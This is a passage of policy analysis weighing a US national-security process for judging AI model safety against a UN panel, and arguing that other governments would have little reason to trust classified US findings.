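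The American arrangement has access and speed that the international bodies lack. The director oversees agencies that can collect secret information, and US intelligence agencies have already tested Mythos with Anthropic on classified systems. A president can get an answer in days, without 40 experts having to agree on it. In June, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a directive for closer partnerships between security agencies and AI companies, which could give the government still more access.

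But other governments have little reason to accept the results. A Chinese official would expect Clayton to say that an American model is safe, or that a Chinese one is dangerous, whether or not it was true. The United States could make such a finding more persuasive by letting reviewers from several countries compare the secret and public versions. It would probably refuse to do this for the most sensitive evidence, and the UN panel could then do little more than record the finding as one government's unconfirmed claim.
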